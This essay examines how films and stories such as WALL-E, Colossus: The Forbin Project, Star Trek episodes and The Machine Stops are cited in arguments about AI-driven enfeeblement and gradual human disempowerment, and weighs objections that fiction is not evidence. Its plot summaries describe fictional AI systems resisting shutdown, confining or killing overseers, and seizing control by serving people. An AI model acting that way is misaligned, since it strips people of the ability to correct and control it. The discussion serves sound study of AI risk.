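# Fiction as evidence in arguments about comfortable human disempowerment by AI

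## The films and the arguments they are cited for

Some AI safety researchers warn that people could lose control of their societies without a war or revolt, by handing one task after another to machines that do it better. Daily life might stay comfortable throughout. Nobody has ever lived in such a society, so writers often use fiction to describe it. A common choice is *WALL-E*, a 2008 Pixar film in which the last humans live on a spaceship, riding in hovering chairs while robots meet their every want. Writers also cite the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, some episodes of *Star Trek*, and a short story from 1909. People disagree about whether these references clarify the warning or distort it.

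### Who cites *WALL-E*

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, published by the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) cite *WALL-E* when discussing the economy. They argue that companies will have to replace staff with AI or lose to rivals that do, much as a clothing firm with hand looms could not keep up with one that used industrial looms. Even if society provided for everyone who lost work, people might come to rely completely on AI, because they would keep handing over functions for convenience as problems grew more complex and events moved faster. This growing complexity would leave even heavier reliance on AI as the only workable response. Once machines did nearly all the intellectual work, and later the physical work, few people would have much reason to learn anything. Eventually nobody would understand how civilisation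 runs, which the paper calls "a scenario not unlike the one depicted in the film WALL-E".

The whole reference is half a sentence in a long paper. Hendrycks and colleagues explained in a footnote that they used stories, imagery and a simplified style to reach a wider audience than the empirical AI researchers they mostly write for.

An earlier example of the comparison appears in TNW's *A beginner's guide to the AI apocalypse* (2020), a series on a technology news site, which gave a full instalment to "Wall-E syndrome". The article admits this is "not a real thing" and uses the phrase for the fear of a future full of oblivious people who can't do the simplest task without a machine. As evidence, it asks how many phone numbers the reader knows by heart. It then gives reasons to doubt the theory: the car replaced the horse-drawn buggy over most of a century without putting transport workers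 out of work, and a search engine is a tool, like fire. The passengers in the film clip look happy, though, and the article's remaining worry is that machines that kept everyone healthy and amused could carry humanity past the point of no return without killing anyone.

Writers continued to cite *WALL-E* after 2023. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, Grey and Segerie (2025) described people who lose skill and confidence by relying on AI, and suggested that readers who had seen the film might recognise its humans in the description. In 2026 Armon Dadgar, co-founder of the cloud software company HashiCorp, argued in an essay for the news site GeekWire that Americans already live in a "WALL-E economy" of apps that sell convenience and vice. His examples included food delivery bought on credit, sports betting by phone, and social media, which he said takes about two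 and a half hours of the average American's day and five hours of a young adult's. He predicted that AI would speed all this up, with betting apps spotting lapsed gamblers and sending them free credits, chatbots posing as romantic partners for lonely people, and social feeds no longer needing human contributors.

Dadgar and TNW, writing six years apart, both compare the resulting people to cattle. The WALL-E passages in the 2023 and 2025 papers don't make that comparison and are much less scornful. Those papers cite the film for a more specific, named concept.

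### Enfeeblement and gradual disempowerment

Enfeeblement is the loss of human skill, knowledge and judgment through reliance on machines. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, defined it a little more broadly, as people becoming "physically or mentally weaker" because AI systems assist them or interfere with them. Their report is about human extinction, and they classed enfeeblement as a social condition that makes extinction more likely. People whose judgment has decayed may mismanage dangerous technologies inherited from earlier generations. Critch and Krueger wanted society to keep measuring attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory, social skills and physical health to detect any general decline. They conceded that most research on how media technology affects health was observational, which made it hard to base policy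 on.

Critch and Krueger did not mention any film in their definition. They listed "association with science fiction" among the things that could damage discussion of AI risk, arguing that people take a danger less seriously when it reminds them of entertainment.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had written about enfeeblement a year earlier in his book *Human Compatible*. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) reports that he compared humanity to the passengers on a cruise ship that machines operate. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at all kinds of tasks.) The passengers may be enjoying themselves, but none of them could run the ship. Russell held that no technical fix would be enough and that the culture would have to value autonomy and ability. Rousse agrees about the culture but argues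 that the damage is to people's capacity to care about anything, and that lost knowledge is only part of that damage.

Grey and Segerie described how the loss might happen. Each decision to let a machine navigate, remember or choose looks sensible on its own, but together these decisions erode people's skills. As an example, Grey and Segerie cite satellite navigation, which they say has already weakened people's spatial reasoning. The most worrying loss on their list is the ability to tell when a machine's advice is bad, because someone without it cannot notice the other losses and relies on the machine more. They think a society could reach a point where it practically could not go back, even if everyone saw the problem.

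Gradual disempowerment is a different kind of loss, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them there. Institutions listen to people partly because they need them, and an institution that can use AI to do its work needs people less. Grey and Segerie describe one part of this process, in which people who lose economic leverage then lose political and social influence. In 2020, Critch and Krueger sketched an extreme case in which autonomous corporations take over finance, then manufacturing, then mining and forestry, until they can sustain and expand an economy among themselves. Humanity then has nothing the corporations want in trade, and so has no means of influencing what they do.

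People in that story can lose influence without becoming weaker or less clever. A surgeon whom no hospital will hire still knows how to operate, at least for some years, but no longer has a say in how hospitals treat patients. Conversely, a driver who can't find her way without satellite navigation has lost a skill but still chooses where to go. Enfeeblement is a loss of ability and gradual disempowerment is a loss of influence, so a society could in principle suffer either one alone.

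Losing skills and losing influence probably reinforce each other. People with no influence have little reason to keep up their skills, and people without skills will struggle to win influence back. But the remedies differ, which is a good reason to keep the terms separate. A country could have excellent schools and still fail to keep its people economically relevant. Critch and Krueger proposed tests and health statistics to address enfeeblement. For the economy of autonomous corporations, they asked for ways to coordinate so that humans, and AI systems that serve them, stay economically relevant.

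The passage that cites *WALL-E* in the 2023 survey does not separate enfeeblement from loss of influence, both of which appear in the film. It describes people who have lost their know-how, which is enfeeblement, and in the next sentence a humanity that "is no longer in effective control", which is a claim about influence.

### The stories

*WALL-E* is set in 2805, about seven hundred years after a giant corporation, Buy n Large, evacuated humanity from an Earth buried in rubbish and left robots behind to clean up. The evacuees' descendants live on a starliner, the Axiom, and have grown so fat and helpless that they travel everywhere by hoverchair. The ship has a human captain, but an autopilot named AUTO steers it. When a probe returns from Earth with a living plant, the captain learns that putting the plant in the ship's detector will send everyone home. AUTO tries to get rid of the plant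 because it has a secret order never to return to Earth. The head of Buy n Large recorded the order in 2110, when he believed the planet was past saving. When the captain tries to override the order, AUTO locks him in his quarters. He escapes, stands up from his chair and switches AUTO off with the manual override, and the ship flies back to Earth.

Some of director Andrew Stanton's decisions in making WALL-E are relevant to its use as a warning. The idea for the passengers' bodies came from a conversation with a physiologist about the effects of prolonged weightlessness, so reliance on robots was not the only cause he had in mind. Stanton also meant the captain to seem unchallenged rather than stupid. He felt that half of a test audience expected the humans to die out soon after landing, so the closing credits show them learning to live on Earth again.

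*Colossus: The Forbin Project* is a much harsher story. The United States gives a supercomputer, Colossus, complete control of its nuclear weapons, believing that a machine will defend the country perfectly. Colossus immediately detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks for a link to it. When the alarmed governments cut the link, each machine launches a missile at the other side's territory. Colossus intercepts the Soviet missile, but the American one destroys an oil field and a nearby town. The governments restore the link and the machines merge. The designer, Charles Forbin, and his colleagues then try to overload Colossus with a doctored program and to secretly disarm the missiles. Colossus has the programmers shot, and later detonates two of the missiles in their silos, killing thousands. It offers mankind "the peace of plenty and content" or death, and tells Forbin that he will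 come to love it. The film ends with his reply, "Never!"

The SF Encyclopedia entry on *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes the two computers as in charge at the end and "likely to stay that way". In its account, the film has the usual message of such stories, that people are better off human and foolish, even at the risk of nuclear war, than ruled by machines. In the sequels to the novel on which the film is based, Martians stop Colossus.

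*Star Trek* featured a caretaker machine, a computer that rules people to protect or serve them, in three episodes in 1967 alone. In "The Return of the Archons", a ruler called Landru mentally controls a planet of placid citizens. The real Landru ended an age of war six thousand years earlier and then died, and a computer he programmed now gives the orders. Captain Kirk and his first officer, Spock, argue to the computer that it is evil because it has destroyed the people's creativity, and it destroys itself. In "The Apple", a machine named Vaal keeps a village of healthy, nearly immortal people in a garden where they have little work beyond feeding it fuel. They have no children because Vaal forbids them to touch. Kirk's crew stops the feeding, and his ship fires on Vaal until its power gives out. Kirk promises the distraught villagers a normal life, but the episode ends without showing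 how they manage.

"I, Mudd", a comedy, is the most relevant of the three to this subject. More than two hundred thousand androids serve a stranded conman, Harry Mudd, and refuse to let him leave. They also tempt members of Kirk's crew, one with engineering knowledge and another with an immortal body. They consider humans too greedy and aggressive to look after themselves, and plan to control all of humanity by serving it in the same way. Kirk and Mudd defeat them with the liar paradox. Kirk tells the android that coordinates the others that everything Mudd says is a lie, Mudd tells it "I am lying", and its mind burns out.

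All three episodes and both films have a machine that gives orders, but the oldest story, Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), almost does without one. In it, people live underground, each alone in an identical room, with a vast Machine that supplies whatever they need. A woman named Vashti is content there, but her son Kuno isn't, and he warns her that the Machine is failing. LitCharts' *The Machine Stops*, a study guide, lists the signs in order: faults in the music, then in the fruit and the beds, and finally an admission by the Machine's committee that the Mending Apparatus, which repairs everything else, has broken. By this time people worship the Machine and no longer have the breathing equipment needed to visit the surface. When it stops, they lose light and air, and the only survivors are people who were already living outside.

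Russell also cites Forster's story. When the publisher HiLoBooks reprinted it as a serial in 2015, the introduction credited Forster with predicting "a WALL-E-type dystopia", so by then the film was the better-known work and could be used to explain the story.

### What work does the film do in each citation?

In their 2023 survey, Hendrycks and colleagues use *WALL-E* to illustrate the last step of an argument that is complete without it. Before mentioning the film, they argue that competition between firms leads to lost know-how, and a reader who has never seen the film can follow and dispute every step.

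A reader who remembers the plot of *WALL-E* could easily come away with a different and more hopeful idea of the danger than the one in the survey. The survey describes gradual disempowerment, but the film opens centuries after any such process has finished. The passengers never handed over control, because they were born on a ship that already ran itself. No firms compete aboard the Axiom. There was only one corporation, and now a single autopilot carries out a dead executive's instructions. People regain control by flipping a switch.

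Grey and Segerie ask less of the film. They mention it only for the condition of the people, and they hedge even that, writing that their outcome "somewhat represents" those people. As a memory aid this seems to me—

or to anyone who has watched the passengers struggle to their feet—fair enough, with the reservation that weightlessness had a part in making those bodies.

The 2020 TNW article uses the film differently, mostly to identify the claim under discussion. It names the fear after the film and shows a clip instead of describing the fear, then spends several paragraphs arguing against it. Its evidence is thin and comes from phone numbers and the history of the car.

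Of the writers who cite *WALL-E*, Dadgar relies on it most heavily. He writes that he has long jokingly called the film "a historical documentary from the future", then says more seriously that each year brings the world closer to its "dark prophecy". He measures the present against the film, and he also takes his alternative from fiction. He would like society to aim for *The Jetsons*, the cartoon series in which, as he sees it, technology empowered people. His complaints about betting, delivery debts and hours on social media rest on whatever evidence he has for each, but most of the reason for thinking that they lead to the same place comes from *WALL-E*.

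## The objection that stories are not evidence

Dadgar predicts the future from a film. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, has warned against doing this since before *WALL-E* came out. He calls the mistake "the logical fallacy of generalization from fictional evidence", a name he first used in a 2003 talk, according to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, an entry on LessWrong, the discussion site where he has published much of his work. Fictional evidence means events that one person invented for a story and another person treats as if they were observed cases that supported a claim about the real world.

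The written argument followed four years later, in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007). Yudkowsky describes trying to introduce the subject of advanced AI and hearing, more than half the time, that he must mean something like the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He answers the reasonable-sounding defence that nobody claims the film is true, and that it's worth using because its writers have already put some thought into the future. His six complaints, some about logic and some about psychology, don't all apply to the same uses of a film.

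### Plots and forecasts

Fiction writers choose events because the plot needs them. Yudkowsky credits this objection to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford University. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) wrote that if television, films and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, people should suspect that they overrate futures that make good stories, because those futures feel familiar. He called this the good-story bias. He argued that humanity suddenly going extinct, with no warning and nobody to take its place, may be much more likely than a robot invasion that human heroes drive off. But it "wouldn't be much fun to watch", so few films show it and people come to think it far-fetched. He recommended giving more credence to boring hypotheses and less to dramatic ones.

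A slow loss of human influence would be very hard to film. Bostrom's survey included a similar scenario among the disasters he called whimpers. In it, machine minds compete with one another, and those that spend resources on things people value but that bring no competitive advantage lose ground to those that don't, so what people value gradually dwindles. His correction for the bias toward good stories therefore supports the warning about gradual disempowerment but weakens the film as evidence for it. Someone who applies the correction should find the centuries of offscreen drift in *WALL-E* more plausible and the struggle at the ship's wheel less so.

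The correction has limits, though. Bostrom offered the bias as a supposition, and he called the data on how people misjudge risks ambiguous. Dullness is not evidence of truth either, since many dull predictions fail. The correction only keeps people from discounting a well-argued hypothesis because it is dull.

There is some historical support for taking undramatic change seriously. Gary Westfahl (2009), a science fiction scholar, listed seven bad assumptions behind the genre's failed predictions. One of them, the "Fallacy of Drama", is that big changes come quickly, through a single event or a single person. In John Taine's *The Time Stream* (1930), a society matches couples by genetic analysis until one bold woman insists on marrying for love and starts a movement. Westfahl contrasts this with American attitudes to unmarried couples living together, which went from strong disapproval in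 the 1950s to general acceptance in the 1970s without any one person setting off the change.

Yudkowsky thinks that a story corrected for drama would still not be a forecast, because a forecaster can spread belief over several outcomes and a storyteller has to pick one. In his parody, a hero creeps through an alien spacecraft holding the only weapon that works on the Space Monsters, which is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus from the ruins of Stonehenge with 45%. Characters may be ignorant, but their author can never write "I don't know". In the comments under the essay, after a reader described trying to write a story by the rules of a role-playing game, Yudkowsky explained that dice would not help. A stock market analyst has to be able to put 60% on a rise and 40% on a fall, but a story has to have the market do one or the other, however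 the author chooses between them.

Stanton also had to commit to specifics when he directed *WALL-E*. A forecaster could have said that one giant firm, several, or a government might end up running everything, but Stanton had to show one of these, and he showed Buy n Large. People then use the film's title as shorthand for its whole scenario, including the hoverchairs and secret orders, and can easily forget how many separate guesses that scenario contains.

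### Ninety-eight bits

Yudkowsky's third complaint is that a film lets people skip the hardest part of thinking about the future. He says that someone who starts by asking whether AIs will put us into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, is "jumping to a 100-bit proposition" without the 98 bits of evidence needed to make the idea worth discussing.

A bit is the information that settles one yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, so each bit halves the number of possibilities. A hundred bits pick out one possibility from 2^100, which is about 1.3 × 10^30. After 98 bits the number left is

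2^100 ÷ 2^98 = 2^2 = 4.

Narrowing the candidates to four takes nearly all the evidence needed to identify the right one. Each of the four then has a one in four chance of being right, and two more bits would identify which one is. If the later evidence only shifts the odds without ruling any candidate out, each bit doubles the odds of the candidate it favors. Odds of 1 to 3 become 128 to 3 after seven bits, or a probability of about 98%.

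Asking "will we end up like *WALL-E*?" puts the film's future among the last four candidates without doing the work of narrowing 100 possible futures to four. The number 100 is illustrative, since nobody has counted the possible futures, and the point doesn't depend on it. Narrowing a million possibilities to four would take about eighteen bits of evidence. According to Yudkowsky, the missing work consists of weighing what one knows and doesn't know, widening one's margins of error, asking which questions matter, and trying to allow for surprises.

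Hendrycks and colleagues did some of that work in their 2023 survey by arguing from competition between firms. One of them may have had the film in mind, but that wouldn't matter, because where an idea came from is a separate question from what supports it. Defenders of fiction reply that suggesting a candidate idea is useful in itself.

### What a film does to a discussion

The other three complaints are about people. A film sets the terms of debate, and Yudkowsky compares this to a negotiation, where whoever controls the terms very nearly controls the result. *The Matrix* brings to mind robot armies and a long war, so people ask who will win. They don't ask how many different kinds of mind an AI could have, or how much depends on the way it starts out. Journalists, he says, ask him whether the future will be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, as if those were the choices. (One reader's suggested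 answer was "No.")

*WALL-E* has no robot army, but it still influences which questions people ask. People who start from the film will tend to ask whether the passengers are happy and whether someone can switch off the autopilot. They are less likely to ask why a hospital or a ministry stopped needing human staff, which is where the argument about gradual disempowerment begins.

People also remember films as if they were history. Yudkowsky concedes that audiences don't take them for prophecy, since nobody who had seen the *Terminator* films hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997. Yet when he says "suppose we build a very smart AI", people ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had really happened on another planet. The previous examples in this debate can have the same effect. Anyone who has watched Colossus, Landru, Vaal and Harry Mudd's androids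 may feel that they have seen four caretaker machines turn into tyrants, though nobody has ever observed a real case.

*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains this habit as a mixture of two biases. Availability is the tendency to judge an event likelier when examples come easily to mind. Anchoring is the tendency to start from whatever figure is at hand and adjust too little. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's classic anchoring experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 15 or 65, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that, and then estimated it. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 15 and 45 in the group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not change the size of the effect, and in other anchoring experiments people usually denied that the irrelevant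 information had influenced them.

Yudkowsky asks how much more we should expect a whole film to shift people's estimates if a number on a wheel can do it. The question is fair, but he had no measurement to answer it. The wheel gave people a number just before they had to estimate one, whereas a film about a spaceship bears less directly on anyone's estimate. Only experiments with actual stories can settle how large their effect is.

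His last complaint, which he considers the most damaging, is that other people's imaginations take the place of one's own. "Remembered fictions rush in and do your thinking for you", he writes. He supports this with a passage from Robert Pirsig about a student who couldn't write because she kept trying to repeat things she had heard. The complaint is hard to test, and it seems to apply much more to people who know one film than to people who know many. A commenter argued roughly this, observing that people who read no science fiction tend to picture the future as the present with silver jumpsuits and jetpacks. Unfortunately, writers on comfortable disempowerment keep returning to the same few titles, so the complaint may apply to them.

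### When would a film be evidence?

Leaving psychology aside, one can state the core of the objection in a line of probability theory. Bayes' rule, which tells a reasoner how far to change a belief on learning something new, gives

odds after = odds before × (chance of the film if the claim is true ÷ chance of the film if the claim is false).

A film is evidence for a claim only if people would be more likely to make it if the claim were true than if it were false. If they would be equally likely to make it either way, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds of the claim don't change, however good the film is.

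For *WALL-E* the fraction is probably close to 1. Stanton was thinking of weightlessness when he designed the passengers' bodies and of a test audience when he made the closing credits hopeful, and neither choice depended on where real societies were heading. One could argue that the fraction is slightly higher, because a country already drifting into dependence gives a satirist more to work with. If it were 1.1, to take an illustrative number, someone who gave the claim a 10% chance before learning of the film should then give it 10.9%.

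*The Bottom Line*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, applies the same test to writing in general. One of two boxes contains a diamond, and the outsides of the boxes carry clues. If the owners can't read the clues and hire people to argue for their boxes, readers can learn something about the owners' finances from the arguments, but nothing about where the diamond is. If a curious person instead writes down all the clues, works through them, and concludes that box B has an 85% chance of holding the diamond, that conclusion is some evidence of where it is, because the clues helped to produce it.

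Yudkowsky does give an author's forecast some weight, a position he reached after mistakenly treating a story as fact himself. In a discussion of whether connecting brains to computers would make people much cleverer, someone argued that the novelist Vernor Vinge evidently thought not, since Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced character in *Marooned in Realtime*, doesn't seem especially powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware and was crippled. He then realised that Tunç had never been crippled, because he had never existed. Vinge chose to write him that way, for reasons that may or may not have included his best guess about the technology, and one can give that choice whatever weight it deserves.

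Some authors deserve more trust than others. Hanson's *The Economics of Science Fiction* describes a loose community around "hard" science fiction, the small part of the genre whose authors try to stay realistic. This community tries to make projections that fit the best understanding of the world. When such a writer has worked out what a machine could do, the result is closer to a note written out of curiosity than to an argument written for hire. Even then, without asking the author, readers have to guess which details came from that analysis and which from the plot.

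Science fiction's famous correct predictions are weaker evidence than they seem. Westfahl attributes Jules Verne's submarine and the Moon landings to the law of averages, since a literature that makes thousands of predictions will get a few right. Films are not independent evidence either, because science fiction writers read and watch one another's work. If two stories describe machines that smother people with care, one may have copied the idea from the other.

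Westfahl also suggests finding the genre's faulty assumptions, rejecting the predictions that rest on them, and presuming that very different predictions are likely to be right. The first two steps can work. David H. Keller's story "The Revolt of the Pedestrians" (1928) has a ruling class that has lost the use of its legs through constant driving, a clear ancestor of the hoverchair. Westfahl answers it with real-world evidence that the spread of labour-saving machines came with a boom in running and weight training. This counts against the prediction of physical decline, but not against a decline in judgment, which is the main worry about enfeeblement. But presuming the opposite of a story is no safer than presuming the story, because if authors choose events without regard to what will happen, their choices aren't evidence in either direction.

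### What each detail costs

The chance that two things are both true can't exceed the chance of either one. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) calls this, the conjunction rule, perhaps the simplest law of probability. Each detail an author adds to a story about the future can therefore only lower the probability that the whole story comes true or leave it unchanged.

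The table splits the future shown in *WALL-E* into six features. The probabilities are invented for illustration. Each feature has a one-half chance of coming true, assuming all the features above it have come true.

| Feature | Chance, given those above | Chance of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| Machines do nearly all the work | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| People can no longer run their society without the machines | 1/2 | 1/4 |
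| People live in comfort | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| A single corporation brought this about | 1/2 | 1/16 |
| One machine holds control, under a secret order | 1/2 | 1/32 |
| People take control back with a manual switch | 1/2 | 1/64 |

The film's full scenario gets a probability of 1/64, or about 1.6%. The warning in the 2023 survey depends only on the first two rows, so it gets 1/4. Adding the third row, that the dependence will also be comfortable, lowers this to 1/8.

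Different numbers would change the size of the gap. If the last four features each had a 90% chance once the first two had happened, the film's probability would be about 16%, not so far below 25%. But no choice of numbers can make the film more probable than the plain claim.

Adding detail to a story cannot make it more probable, but many people judge it as if it did. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter describes an experiment at a congress of professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave significantly higher estimates, although its scenario was a special case of the first. In another study, business students due to travel to Bangkok were willing to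 pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, but only $13.90 for insurance on the flights both ways and $7.44 for insurance on the entire trip.

The New Atlantis (2009) disputed this reading in its report on a talk in which Yudkowsky went through such findings, objecting that "plausible does not mean probable". On this view, people who prefer the detailed version are judging which story is more coherent rather than which is more probable. That may well explain some of the results, but it does not easily explain a bet that Tversky and Kahneman offered to 125 students, on a die with four green faces and two red ones. The students were not asked what sounded plausible. They chose a sequence of colours and would win $25 if it turned up in twenty rolls. One of the sequences was another with an extra green at the front, so it could never appear without the shorter one.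 Even so, 65% bet on the longer sequence.

Sceptics can also conclude too much from *WALL-E*. By the table's numbers, the survey's claim has a 16 in 64 chance of coming true, and a future like the film's accounts for only one of those 16 chances. A critic who shows that the film's future is absurd has ruled out that one chance but not the other 15.

### Comparisons made after an argument

These points defeat an argument that infers its conclusion from a film, but it is less clear that they defeat one that supports the conclusion on other grounds and then compares it to a film.

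The complaints about plots, probability distributions and skipped work all concern what a film can prove. They count against Dadgar's prediction, which relies on *WALL-E*, but barely affect the argument by Hendrycks and colleagues, which doesn't need the film.

The complaints about framing and memory apply whatever the writer was trying to prove. Anchoring happens even when people know that the anchor is irrelevant, so a footnote explaining that the film is only an illustration might not help much. Order may matter. In the conversations Yudkowsky complains about, the film comes first and makes it harder to consider anything else, whereas readers of the survey meet the argument before the film. A year later, though, they could still remember the hoverchairs rather than the argument.

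Readers of the essay discussed this question in the comments. One asked whether a writer on AI could mention *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel in which an AI's moral programming breaks down under conditions its designer hadn't considered, as one way this could happen. Another was writing a paper on self-replicating machines that kill civilisations, and had decided only to credit the novelist Fred Saberhagen with the basic concept. This commenter thought a vivid story could raise people's estimate of one particular risk. But some listeners to the commenter's talks on the subject had not taken it very seriously, and the commenter suspected that a reference to science fiction makes a whole argument sound like science fiction. Critch and Krueger had the same worry about AI. The commenter's rule of thumb was to cite fiction only where it is directly relevant, where there is a valid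 reason to credit it, and where it won't distort readers' thinking too much.

By that rule, the survey's half-sentence is borderline. The film is relevant, but the argument borrows nothing from Pixar that needs crediting, and nobody has measured how the reference affects readers. Bostrom's 2002 paper follows the rule more closely. Bostrom first warned in his own words of a world government stable enough to halt human progress permanently, then called Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* "a well-known scenario of this type". Although he had named the good-story bias, he was willing to cite a novel as an illustration, and he did not treat it as a reason to expect the danger.

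A film supplies direct evidence about only one subject, the person watching it. The pseudonymous author Gyrodiot (2020) argues in *Learning from counterfactuals* that the events in a story are invented but the viewer's reaction is real, and that people can learn from it what they care about. A commenter replied that it is hard to keep the reaction while discarding the plot. If a novelist shows a policy leading to a happy ending, readers who love the ending may come to favour the policy, even though the novelist invented the link between the two. Similarly, viewers of *WALL-E* may turn against relying on AI because they dislike the outcome the film shows. Someone who recoils from life aboard the Axiom has learned something about how they want to live, but not whether relying on AI would lead to that life.

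## The charge that fear of AI is itself borrowed from fiction

Yudkowsky wanted people to set films aside so that they could think properly about advanced AI. Some critics suspect that very little of the concern would remain without the fiction. In their view, the idea that machines might take control comes from novels and films, and the researchers who worry about it are treating a fictional plot as a prediction.

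Most of these critics care more about the harm AI does now. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) places such critics in a camp of critical scholars, alongside a camp that warns of catastrophe and another that wants to unleash the technology. It analyses the outlooks of all three camps, including the critics', as narratives.

### Heffernan's history of an idea

Teresa Heffernan, a professor of English, makes the fullest version of the charge in *Orga is not Mecha* (2023). She was responding to an open letter of May 2023 whose signatories, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war and pandemics. The letter came from the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, is the first author of the 2023 survey that cites *WALL-E*. Heffernan quotes the Center's web version of that survey for its warning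 about rogue machines, but she doesn't discuss *WALL-E*.

She traces the fear to Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which the people of Erewhon, afraid that machines will evolve and rule them, destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years. Butler later explained that he had been playing with a "specious misuse of analogy" by applying Darwin's theory of living things to machines.

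Heffernan thinks the mathematician Alan Turing missed the joke in Butler's *Erewhon*. Turing listed the novel in the bibliography of his 1950 paper on machine intelligence, and in 1951 he wrote that we should expect machines to take control as they do in *Erewhon*. In the 1960s Irving John Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park, speculated about an "ultraintelligent" machine and remarked that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously.

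Heffernan moves from Turing and Good to the transhumanists, who hope to use technology to escape the limits of the body, including death. They were a fringe group in 1994, when their Extropy Institute had about 300 members. Bostrom left that circle, founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Heffernan argues that money from technology billionaires then made the old ideas academically respectable, although their promoters still offered fiction instead of evidence. She contrasts this with climate science, where researchers have spent decades testing hypotheses against observations and have met delay and denial, while investors put billions into AI.

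At this point, Heffernan says, the fiction has become a myth, which the critic Frank Kermode defined as a fiction that people no longer consciously hold to be one. She thinks this myth helps the industry because it treats the machine as an agent. The threat of a rogue machine draws attention away from the companies that own the machines and what they do, such as using enormous resources, concentrating wealth, spying on people and relying on hidden, badly paid labour. Some in the industry may encourage this cynically, but she thinks the sincere believers are engaged in psychological displacement, an unconscious defence in which they fear autonomous machines because they can't face the damage their own industry does.

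### Her films, and some problems with the history

Heffernan still wants people to learn from fiction, but by reading it as comment on the time that produced it. Her model is Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), which introduced the word "robot". In the play, a factory director promises such abundance that nobody will be poor or need to work. Instead the owners grow rich, workers lose their jobs, governments turn the robots into soldiers, and nearly everyone dies. Heffernan reads the play as an attack on treating production and speed as progress. Of all her examples, it is the closest to comfortable disempowerment because it starts with an offer of comfort.

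Heffernan mainly compares two films by Stanley Kubrick. Kubrick consulted Good and Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, for *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), and came away believing that the world would soon be full of machines as intelligent and emotional as people. The film's computer, HAL, then became a goal for AI researchers, so scientists inspired by fiction had advised on a film that inspired more scientists. Kubrick later developed *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001) as a fairy tale, and Steven Spielberg directed it after Kubrick's death. In the film, a company in a flooded New York sells a robot boy, David, who hears the story of Pinocchio, insists that "stories are real", and goes looking for the Blue Fairy to make him human. Heffernan compares the AI industry to David because she thinks neither can tell stories from facts.

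The link from *Erewhon* to Turing is weaker than Heffernan suggests. In the passage she quotes, Turing argues that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, wouldn't die, and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concludes that we should therefore expect them to take control, and only then mentions Butler's novel. His reasons are thin, and Heffernan could fairly have attacked them, but removing *Erewhon* from the passage would not make the argument any stronger or weaker. Bostrom is an awkward example too, since he named the good-story bias in 2002, three years before he founded the Oxford institute.

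The claim about displacement is harder to assess, because Heffernan offers no way to tell an unconscious defence from an honest opinion. Grba (2026), an artist and researcher in Belgrade, suggests that some of the speculation about AI has a simpler motive, the temptation to exploit the turmoil around it. An investigator could at least look for evidence of that motive in accounts and emails.

### Skynet and the pool of worry

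Agar and Vilaça (2025) make a more modest complaint in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, and grant that the danger could be real. They accept that an AI far beyond human ability is possible and may be close, but argue that Skynet, the computer that sets out to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, makes it hard for people to judge sensibly how much to worry about it.

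Agar and Vilaça call Skynet a charismatic threat. The sociologist Max Weber used "charisma" for the quality that makes people treat a leader as superhuman, and conservationists apply the word to animals. The Siberian tiger gets far more public sympathy than the sandy blind mole-rat, which is also endangered. They think climate change, like the mole-rat, lacks charisma. People in rich countries mostly see it as odd weather and turbulence on holiday flights, while the poor bear the worst of it.

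Charisma matters because people have what the psychologist Elke Weber calls a "finite pool of worry", so a new fear tends to take attention from an old one. Agar and Vilaça therefore separate two causes of a change in worry. An intrinsic cause is fresh evidence about the threat, such as a scientific report that climate damage is speeding up. An extrinsic cause is anything else, such as a well-acted film. Their example is *The Last of Us*, a television series in which a fungus wipes out most of humanity. *Scientific American* reported that no species in the fungus's genus infects fish, amphibians or mammals, so the series alone gave viewers no good reason to fear the fungus, though a paper documenting infected mice would have.

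Agar and Vilaça draw on the economist Robert Shiller to explain how an extrinsic cause gets so strong. In *Narrative Economics* (2019), Shiller argued that simple stories that spread like viruses often influence people's economic choices, whereas older models assume that people calmly calculate returns. He conjectured that one such story, that cryptocurrency is the future of money, keeps people investing through scandals that ought to scare them off. Agar and Vilaça think stories about extinction spread in the same way, and that Hollywood spreads them very efficiently. Almost everyone who hears a warning about Skynet already knows what Skynet is. Journalists bring it up whenever they interview a technologist, and less exciting issues, such as workers losing their jobs to AI or the environmental damage from powering it, get less serious attention.

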